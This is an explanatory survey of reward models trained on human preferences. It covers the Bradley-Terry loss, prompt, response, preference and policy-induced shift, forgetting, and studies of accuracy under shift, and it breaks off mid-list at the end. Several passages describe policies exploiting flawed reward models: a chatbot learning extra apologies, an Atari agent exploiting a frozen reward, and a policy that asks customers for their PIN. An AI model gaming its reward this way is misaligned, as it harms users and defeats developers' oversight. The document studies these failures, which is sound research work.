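# Reward models trained on human preferences: failures under distribution shift and forgetting across tasks

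## What a reward model is and what can shift

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to the output of another system, usually a language model. To train it, developers ask people to compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the network learns to give that answer the higher score. Developers then use the scores to train the language model or to pick among its answers. They learn the score from comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can tell which of two replies they prefer. Reward models are a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turned raw text predictors into chat assistants, and developers also use them for image and video generators.

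A reward model's score is an estimate from a finite sample of human comparisons. It is most reliable when the questions, answers and judges resemble those in the sample, but all three tend to change in use. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. Developers can collect new comparisons and train the model further, but training on a new subject can make its scores on an old one less accurate, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

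### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, a recipe that much later work follows. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected 33,000 prompts from them and from users of its API. For each prompt, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses, most of them from early versions of the assistant. Each ranking was then split into *preference pairs*, which consist of two responses and a label for the one the contractor preferred. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch fixed this.

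Labels can also come from sources other than people. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey, lists language models acting as judges, hand-written rules, and tools such as compilers. The training procedure is the same whatever the source.

The network starts as a pretrained language model, which converts a text into a vector at each token (a word or piece of a word). The model's last layer converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace this layer with a linear map that outputs a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard design, in which the map takes the vector at the final token, by which point the network has processed the whole prompt and response. Training then adjusts the new layer and the old ones together, usually for one pass over the data.

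Once the network is ready, developers have several uses for it. In reinforcement learning, the *policy* (the model that writes the responses) produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

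Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy before training. The KL divergence measures, in nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids the compute needed for training. The system draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the top score, without changing the policy's weights. Developers can also use the reward model to filter data by sampling a batch of answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more, according to Lambert), keeping those with high scores and fine-tuning the policy on them.

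These uses depend on different properties of the score. Best-of-$n$ only needs the score to rank answers to the same prompt correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring answers across a whole dataset compares answers to different prompts, although each preference pair used in training compares answers to the same prompt.

### The loss and the metrics

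To turn labels into a training signal, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly all of them use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The *reward margin* of a pair is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that a person would choose as the label records. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a coin flip. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of this probability,

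$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the preferred response and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. A pair with a margin of 2 costs 0.13, a pair with a margin of 0 costs 0.69, and a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round by 2 costs 2.13. The pull on the weights fades as a pair becomes well separated, so training spends most of its effort on pairs that the model still gets wrong or finds close.

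The logistic form is used for convenience. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats it as a local approximation to a messier process in which labels also reflect fatigue, the wording of the instructions, and real disagreement about values.

The most common test is *preference accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) count a tie as half in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Random scoring gets 50%, but the practical ceiling is well short of 100% because people disagree about which response is better. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If the labels on each pair are independent draws from the same distribution, that agreement rate puts the highest possible accuracy at predicting a single label between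 about 73% (if every pair is either unanimous or a pure toss-up) and 84% (if all pairs are equally contentious). A reward model with 75% accuracy on labels like these could therefore be close to the ceiling or some way below it.

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while *calibration*, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, also depends on the size of the margin. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, define the confidence on a pair as the Bradley–Terry probability of whichever response scores higher. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident on each of 100 pairs should rank about 80 of them correctly. To compute the *expected calibration error*, they sort the pairs into ten equal-width bins by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence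 and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of pairs in it. With two responses, the confidence is never below 0.5, so the lower bins stay empty.

Good calibration would justify treating a higher score as a predictable gain in human approval. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) makes this argument for its own reward models, whose scores matched human choices well, but with two conditions. The scores are trustworthy "at least on-distribution with the training set", and only within the range of scores that the calibration test covered. Reinforcement learning is designed to raise scores, so it can move outputs away from the training distribution and push scores beyond the tested range.

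### Explicit, implicit and generative reward models

The network described so far, a language model with a linear layer on top, is an *explicit* scalar reward model. Its score is $r(x,y)=\langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the vector that the language model computes for the prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $u$ is the new layer's weight vector. Because the model scores one response at a time, running it over thousands of samples takes little compute, but it gives no reasons for its scores.

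An *implicit* reward model is a by-product of a different training method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the reinforcement learning objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form: the starting policy, reweighted by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

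$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is intractable because it sums over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves a loss on the policy's own probabilities. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and then compute an implicit reward from it as $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. With $\beta=0.1$, a response whose log-probability has risen by 20 nats gets a reward of 2. Razin and colleagues point out that explicit and implicit reward models can share the same data, loss and initial language model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. Comparing them is therefore useful for studying generalisation.

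A *generative* reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. In the version that *EnGRICH* (2026) formalises, the model takes a prompt and two responses, writes a critique comparing them, and then picks the better one. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model to do this, and others train one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the training signal is usually whether the verdict matches the label. A model can reach the right verdict through a poor critique, so recent work, surveyed in *RightDiff* (2026), also supervises the reasoning. A verdict alone doesn't provide a reward margin. One way to get a numerical score is to ask the model whether a response is good and use the probability it gives to the word "Yes".

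### Four ways the data can change

Collecting preference data involves three steps, and each has its own source of randomness. Prompts arrive from somewhere, some model writes responses to them, and somebody labels the results. The probability of one training example is the product

$$p(x,y_1,y_2,\ell)=p(x)\;\,p(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;\,p(\ell\mid x,y_1,y_2),$$

with $\ell$ for the label. For InstructGPT, users and contractors supplied $p(x)$, OpenAI's models supplied the responses, and the contractors' judgement, together with their written instructions, supplied the labels. A change in any factor takes the reward model *out of distribution*, away from the source of its training data. Test data from the same source is *in-distribution*.

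A bank might train a reward model on questions from credit-card customers, answers from its current chatbot, and labels from its call-centre staff.

*Prompt shift* is a change in $p(x)$. For example, the bank starts selling mortgages and gets questions about fixed rates and surveys that are unlike any in the training set.

*Response shift* is a change in $p(y_1,y_2\mid x)$ while the prompts stay the same. It occurs, for example, when the bank buys a chatbot from another supplier that answers the familiar card questions in long lists with headings. A similar problem arises in direct preference optimisation when the model that generated a public dataset's responses is unavailable. Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, so that its outputs are closer to those of the model that wrote them.

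*Preference shift* is a change in $p(\ell\mid x,y_1,y_2)$ that occurs when the labellers or their criteria change. After a regulator's complaint, for example, the bank tells its staff to favour answers that quote the exact terms over friendly paraphrases. In the InstructGPT project, contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. After a preference shift, even a reward model that reproduces the old labels perfectly is wrong, because the standard of quality has changed. If only the prompts or responses change, the old standard still applies, and the reward model fails only if it extrapolates that standard badly.

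*Policy-induced shift* is response shift caused by training the policy against the reward model. Suppose the bank's staff slightly preferred answers that open with an apology, and the reward model learned this preference. The bank then trains its chatbot to get higher scores from the reward model, and soon every answer opens with two apologies, which were rare in the training pairs. A new supplier's chatbot also writes differently, but training against the reward model moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

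The concern predates chat assistants. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, wrote that a reward model should be accurate "off-policy, on states the agent has never visited", so that its scores can steer the agent towards good behaviour it has not yet tried and away from bad behaviour. They judged shift to be a worse problem for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward model is intact. They also reprinted a result from an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in which an agent exploited a frozen reward model. They did not know of a principled solution, but as stopgaps they suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing them to a person, or widening the training data until it covered every relevant case.

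In real datasets, these changes usually occur together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models trained on labels from weaker models, describes each preference dataset as having its own prompts, response styles, annotation protocol and artefacts. A drop in accuracy from one public dataset to another therefore combines the effects of prompt, response and preference shift, and its size does not show which shift caused it. To separate the effects of prompt and response shift, LeVine and colleagues translated only the prompts into another language, then only the responses, and kept the original labels throughout.

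### Forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a large loss of performance on an earlier task caused by training on a later one. Suppose the bank continues training its reward model on mortgage comparisons. The model becomes more accurate on mortgage questions, but it now ranks answers to the old card questions worse than it did before, even though those questions have not changed.

Under distribution shift the inputs change and the weights stay fixed. In forgetting the weights change and the old inputs return. The two call for different measurements. Write $\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta)$ for the preference accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ on test set $D$. The cost of shift is

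$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(\theta)-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(\theta),$$

one set of weights on two test sets. (The new test set may simply be harder or have noisier labels, so even this gap needs some care.) The cost of forgetting is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{before}})-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{after}}),$$

two sets of weights on one test set. A developer who tests the updated model only on the new domain will miss the forgetting entirely, because the number that fell belongs to a test nobody reran. The risk is greatest for those who take shift seriously, since the obvious repair for a reward model that fails on mortgage questions is to train it on mortgage questions.

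## Why comparisons do not fix the reward outside the training data

A reward model trained on comparisons of answers about credit cards may fit them perfectly and still misjudge answers about mortgages. Many scoring functions fit the same comparisons equally well, and they can disagree sharply about an answer unlike any in the training data. More comparisons of the same kind don't resolve the disagreement, because all of those functions fit the new ones too. The reward is therefore *underdetermined*. The labels narrow it to a family of functions, and factors other than the labels determine which one training produces.

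### A free constant for every prompt

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the reward only through the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone and define $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y^{+})-r'(x,y^{-})=r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-}),$$

so every margin, every predicted probability and the loss itself stay the same. A reward model could add 50 points to every answer about credit cards without any effect on its training loss.

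Whether this freedom is harmful depends on how the reward is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. The ambiguity is harmless for an application if all the rewards that would produce identical data, even in infinite quantity, lead to the same result there. Best-of-$n$ sampling passes the test because adding $c(x)$ to all $n$ scores does not change which answer scores highest. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also passes, because the constant multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring answers across a whole dataset fails because it favours prompts with a large $c(x)$.

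Combining several reward models can fail for the same reason. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own $c(x)$. They add a small penalty, $\eta\,(r(x,y^{+})+r(x,y^{-}))^2$, which fixes $c(x)$ by pulling the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

If comparisons left only a constant per prompt undetermined, any two models trained on the same pairs would differ by the same amount on every answer to a given prompt. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compares ten reward models fine-tuned on the same data, all starting from Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model from Google. In each of four categories of test pairs, the variance of the ten scores for the same answer averaged more than 4. Harmless differences in the constant could explain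 only part of that variance, because the gap between models' scores was not the same for every answer to a prompt.

### Features that never vary on their own

To see where the remaining freedom comes from, consider a linear reward $r(x,y)=w\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists the features of an answer and $w$ their weights. The explicit reward model of the previous section has this form, with the language model's vector as $\phi$. The loss on a pair depends on $w$ only through $w\cdot d$, where $d=\phi(x,y^{+})-\phi(x,y^{-})$ is the difference in features. If some direction $v$ satisfies $v\cdot d=0$ for every training pair, then $w$ and $w+tv$ have the same loss for any number $t$.

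Suppose answers have two features, quality and length, and the better answer in every training pair scores 1 higher on both, so $d=(1,1)$. In a new pair, the better answer still scores 1 higher on quality but 1 lower on length, so $d=(1,-1)$.

| Weights (quality, length) | Margin on training pairs | Loss per training pair | Margin on the new pair | Probability given to the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
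| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.13 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (−1, 3) | 2 | 0.13 | −4 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.50 |

The weights $(-1,3)$ penalise quality, and no number of training pairs like these would reveal the mistake. The first two rows differ by $(3,-3)$, which is perpendicular to $(1,1)$ and so has no effect on the loss.

Gradient descent settles on one way to divide the weight between quality and length, even though the training pairs don't favor any. Each step on a pair adds a multiple of $(1-\sigma(w\cdot d))\,d$ to the weights. If the weights start at zero and every $d$ equals $(1,1)$, the two weights stay equal throughout training, and the model gives each response in the new pair a probability of 1/2.

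The equal split between quality and length also depends on the units. If length is measured so that it differs by 3 in each training pair, gradient descent finds weights for quality and length in the ratio 1 to 3. At a training margin of 2 these are $(0.2, 0.6)$. On the new pair, where the better answer is now shorter by 3, the margin is $-1.6$ and the probability of preferring the better answer is 0.17. If quality differs by 3 instead, the same calculation gives 0.83. The feature that varies more in the network's representation gets more weight, and that representation exists before anyone labels a pair. This is one possible source of the length bias that researchers have measured in trained reward models.

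Real preference labels reflect many more considerations. In Zhao's example, a rater comparing two answers to a medical question prefers a cautious one to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers they would choose.

### Margin and connectivity

In the example, one training pair in which the better answer is shorter could in principle break the tie. In practice such pairs may exist but be rare, so a developer needs to know how many are enough. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive a bound in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that depends on two properties they call margin and connectivity.

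Here, *margin* means the gap $\Delta_{r^{*}}$ between two test answers' scores under the true reward $r^{*}$. A reward model's estimate of the margin has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the margin, so the estimate can be less accurate when the margin is wide.

*Connectivity* measures how well the training pairs control that error. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of scoring functions that the model can represent, and $\Delta_f$ the margin that a function $f$ gives to a pair. In the version that applies to any set of test pairs,

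$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal{H}}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}.$$

The formula uses the two scoring functions that agree most closely on training pairs relative to how much they disagree on test pairs. If training and test pairs have the same distribution, $\lambda$ is 1. If two functions agree on every training pair but not on the test pairs, $\lambda$ is 0, as in the quality-and-length example. For a list of items with one score each, $\lambda$ is 0 when the items split into two groups with no comparisons between them.

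For linear rewards, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $dd^{\top}$ over training pairs, after rescaling by the same average over test pairs. In the running example, suppose the better answer is shorter in a share $p$ of the training pairs and in half of the test pairs. The connectivity is then $2p$ for $p$ up to one half, so it is 0.02 if the better answer is shorter in 1% of training pairs.

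The main result assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that $\mathcal{H}$ contains the true reward, and that scores are bounded. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data,

$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ \sup_{k>0}\left[\,P_{\text{test}}\big(|\Delta_{r^{*}}|\ge k\big)-\frac{D\cdot\mathrm{Comp}(\mathcal{H},\delta)}{k^{2}\lambda}\right].$$

The first term is the share of test pairs whose true scores differ by at least $k$. The second bounds the share on which the learned margin is off by at least $k$. $D$ is a constant, and $\mathrm{Comp}$ grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with the number of training pairs. The second term is 50 times as large with $\lambda=0.02$ as with $\lambda=1$. Since $\mathrm{Comp}$ typically varies inversely with the square root of the number of training pairs, restoring the same guarantee would take about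 2,500 times as many pairs. Collecting more pairs in which the shorter answer is better would be far less work.

This is a lower bound on accuracy, so in theory a reward model can still succeed when connectivity is poor. Some functions are then hard to learn, but the true reward may not be one of them. In simulations with 16 items and a known true reward, however, Pukdee and colleagues found that low connectivity reliably came with poor accuracy. They varied the rejected answers from very easy to very hard, and both extremes lowered connectivity. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, and in a further test, raising connectivity did not help when the true margins were too small.

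They then tried the idea on real data. For each of four public preference datasets, they trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs by fitting a linear layer on frozen vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. They tested all four reward models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, with new labels from a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
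|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit posts) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but gives higher accuracy than the two safety-focused datasets, plausibly because its connectivity is higher. The rest of the table fits this explanation less well. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but is no less accurate. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity to its own test set than SHP does, and its value is 0.0009, when identical distributions would give 1. This is probably because a smallest eigenvalue, estimated from 10,000 pairs in a space of thousands of dimensions, mostly reflects whichever direction the sample covered worst. The table also uses margins of the learned reward, whereas the theorem concerns the true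 reward, and the datasets differ in who labelled them as well as in what they cover. With only four data points, the table is weak support for using connectivity as a practical diagnostic. The argument about directions not covered by the training pairs doesn't depend on this evidence.

### Low training error and high regret

Average accuracy on a fixed test set is a lenient standard, because a policy trained against the reward model produces its own answers, which may differ from those in the test set. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) instead studied *regret*, how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They define error as the average gap between learned and true reward, as a fraction of the true reward's range. They call a training distribution $D$ *safe*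 if every policy that is optimal under a reward model with error at most $\epsilon$ on $D$ has regret below a chosen limit $L$.

Low error does give a guarantee of sorts. If $D$ gives every possible answer some probability, then a small enough $\epsilon$ makes it safe. The trouble is how small. For a single prompt, their sufficient condition reduces to

$$\epsilon<\frac{D_{\min}\,L}{\sqrt{2}},$$

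where $D_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest answer, and they proved that the bound is tight to within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. A language model can produce so many different answers that $D_{\min}$ is minuscule, and no realistic amount of training would get the error below it.

Suppose a bank's customers ask how to dispute a charge. A correct answer has true reward 1 and makes up 60% of the training data, a vague answer has reward 0.5 and makes up 39%, and an answer that tells the customer to send their PIN has reward 0 and makes up 1%. The learned reward is exact on the first two but gives the third 1.1. Its average error is $0.01\times1.1=0.011$, about 1% of the range, which would look excellent on a validation set. The policy that maximises the learned reward always asks for the PIN, so its regret is 1.

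More generally, $D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and $D$ gives a total probability of less than $\epsilon$ to everything that policy does. A reward model can then misjudge that policy's behaviour and be right about everything else, with almost no increase in training error. If at least $1/\epsilon$ policies have regret of at least $L$ and no behaviour in common, every possible $D$ is unsafe, because its probabilities sum to one and cannot give them all more than $\epsilon$. Fluri and colleagues argue that chatbots can easily meet this condition, since a harmful answer can be written in many styles, for example with a cat emoji in place of every space. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, a hundred such styles would be enough.

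These results concern errors in the reward itself, which nobody observes when training on comparisons. The failures can still occur when training on preferences, because a small error in the reward implies a small value of many common training losses, including preference losses. The guarantee is harder to extend to preference losses, because they can be low while the reward is far off, as the free constant shows.

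Noise in the labels makes rare comparisons even more dangerous. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a case in which the data contains many comparisons of one pair of actions and only one comparison of another pair. The single comparison favours the worse action with probability of about 0.27, and when it does, the reward that best fits the data leads to a suboptimal choice. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however often the first pair is compared. A pessimistic learner, which scores each choice by the lowest reward consistent with the data, avoids this loss as data accumulates.

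Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy out of regions outside the training data. Fluri and colleagues found that regularisation shifts the threshold for failure but doesn't remove it. When the data distribution $D$ covers everything and the reward model's error is small enough, the regularised policy is guaranteed to have lower regret than the reference policy, provided the reference policy could be improved. But $D$ is still unsafe if it gives the worst policy's behaviour a probability of at most $\epsilon/(1+C)$, where $C$ is a finite number that depends on the penalty. Similarly, they proved that standard RLHF with a KL penalty can fail whenever each prompt has a bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

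The reason is that the penalty grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. Take $\beta=0.1$ and a bad answer with probability one in a million under the reference policy. If all other answers have the same score, the best policy gives the bad one 99% of the probability once its score leads by

$$0.1\times(\ln 10^{6}+\ln 99)\approx1.8.$$

If the training pairs are sampled from the reference policy, only about one pair in 500,000 contains that answer, so the data can do almost nothing to correct its score. If the answer's probability under the reference policy is instead one in a trillion, the lead it needs rises only to 3.2, while training pairs that contain it become a million times rarer.

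### What pretraining adds

Fluri and colleagues describe their analysis as worst-case. A single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to find it. They expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, and they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause.

There is good reason to expect pretrained reward models to do better than these proofs suggest, because pretraining can extend a preference to answers that no rater saw. The bad reward models in the proofs can change one answer's score without changing any other, which a pretrained network can't easily do. With frozen features, a training step on a pair with feature difference $d$ changes the score of any other answer, with features $\phi$, in proportion to $\phi\cdot d$. If the network represents a harmful answer with emojis much as it represents the plain version,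 then lowering the plain version's score also lowers the score of the version with emojis.

Limiting the model to a fixed set of features doesn't guarantee protection, though. The connectivity figures in the table above already assume frozen features, and Pukdee and colleagues note that a more flexible model can have at most the same connectivity. Any protection depends on the particular solution reached in training, which depends on the features the network starts with.

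Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models trained on the same preferences differ. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of those answers presumably had nearly equal scores. However, models with a different pretraining seed also scored the picked answers significantly lower than the model that had picked them, and this gap remained in larger models. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more closely,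 which suggests they share mistakes.

Differences between model families are easier to interpret. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. They then scored every token in the vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models' word probabilities showed the same split before any reward training. One-word answers are a narrow test, but they are a nearly pure case of underdetermination, because ordinary preference data contains few comparisons that would determine whether "love" should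 score higher than "freedom".

More data helped, but with 77,000 pairs the gap between the Llama and Gemma families narrowed early in training and then levelled off about a third of the way through. Christian and colleagues estimate that offsetting the difference takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. In an exploratory run with a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, the gap to the other two remained even after 100,000 pairs.

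## Accuracy on new prompts, responses and datasets

Outside their training data, reward models' measured losses in preference accuracy range from nothing to more than 15 points, depending on whether the prompts, the responses or the labeling standard has changed. In theory a reward model can fail completely on such data, though pretraining gives some reason to expect better.

### Changing the prompts or the responses alone

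LeVine and colleagues translated prompts and responses separately into French, Spanish and German. They used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021. Each prompt was a text to summarise, and the responses were pairs of summaries.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
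| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points, and translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that anything an odd prompt adds to both responses' scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Another is that the model made little use of the prompt. In a further experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. Robustness to prompt shift is a flaw if it comes from judging summaries with little regard to the source text.

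Changing words at random also let the researchers vary the size of the shift. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With many words changed, confidence collapsed too, and calibration became better than on normal English text. The model was not more useful as a result, since a model that is 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which response is better. The original labels may also no longer hold for badly garbled summaries. Small shifts are more worrying, because the responses look normal enough to keep the model's confidence high. Translating the responses had a similar effect to changing about 15% of the words in English ones.

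LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, with a quantity called the energy score:

$$S=-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

A high $S$ means that both responses scored low, which was taken as a sign of distance from the training set. Given one translated and one normal pair, the detector ranked them correctly 73% of the time when the responses were translated, 63% when the prompts were, and 77% when both were, compared with 50% by chance. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the false-positive rate was between 60% and 72%, too high for most practical uses.

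A better threshold is unlikely to fix this detector, because the energy score depends on the constant $c(x)$, which preference training does not determine. The detector can also fail to distinguish two familiar but bad responses from two unfamiliar ones.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran controlled tests on newer models. To create response shift, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, generated new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B, and had GPT-4 label them using the dataset's original protocol. To create prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles labelled by the same people. In three more settings, they changed everything at once by training on one public dataset and testing on five others.

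The main comparison was between explicit reward models and the implicit ones produced by direct preference optimisation. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Across the five shifted settings, the implicit models were less accurate by 3 points on average and by 7 at most.

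Distribution shift reduced accuracy by more than the difference between the two kinds of reward model. In the three mixed settings, explicit models averaged 76.6% on held-out pairs from their own dataset and 66.3% on the other datasets, while implicit models averaged 76.7% and 63.5%. The explicit model was also more useful for training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label new data for a small Gemma policy. After two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

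Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, found a wider gap between implicit and explicit reward models on some out-of-distribution data. On chat data, implicit models averaged 50% and explicit ones 63%. On safety data the averages were 68% and 71%, so the paper's description of nearly all the implicit models' out-of-distribution results as close to 50% is true only of chat. Liu, Shen and colleagues attribute the weak results to implicit reward models still being language models, which favour responses in their own style. That is plausible for chat, but it does not explain why the gap was so small on safety data.

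### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A drop from 76.6% to 66.3% combines the effect of distribution shift with differences in difficulty between the test sets. Holding the test set fixed and changing the training set gives a fairer comparison. Lin and colleagues report enough detail to do this for explicit reward models based on Gemma-2B. On test pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the model trained on that dataset scored 70.4%, the one trained on UltraFeedback scored 58.0%, and the one trained on Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by users of a public website, scored 54.2%. On Arena's test pairs, however, the UltraFeedback model scored 74.4% and the Arena model 74.1%, so training on a different dataset did not reduce accuracy. UltraFeedback is about 15 times as large as Arena and draws its prompts from many sources, so it may cover Arena's pairs better than Arena covers UltraFeedback's.

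*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* systematically makes this kind of comparison for reward models trained on imperfect labels. It uses *weak-to-strong training*, in which a strong model (the student) learns from labels written by a weaker one (the teacher). This setup imitates a problem developers expect to face, in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The study uses three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. Each one goes through the same steps:

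1. Half of the training pairs, with their original labels, train the weak teacher.
2. The teacher labels the other half. Each label is a probability $q$ that one response is better.
3. The strong student learns from those probabilities and never sees an original label.
4. A second strong model learns from original labels, as a reference for what the student could have achieved.
5. Every model takes a test on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on the other two datasets in its category, with no further training.

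The teachers were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and the students were 8-billion-parameter models from the same two families. Results are averages over three random seeds.

The datasets differ in their raters, labels and response lengths. In Anthropic Helpful, people chose between two chatbot replies, and the preferred replies average 56 tokens. In HelpSteer3, several people graded each pair, and the preferred replies average 389 tokens. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. Among the harmlessness datasets, Anthropic Harmless also records human choices, PKU-SafeRLHF records which response is safer, and RAIL contains scores for responses on several criteria for responsible AI.

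Let $A_m(S,T)$ be the accuracy on dataset $T$ of a student trained on dataset $S$, and $A_w(S,T)$ the same for its teacher. The study reports three differences:

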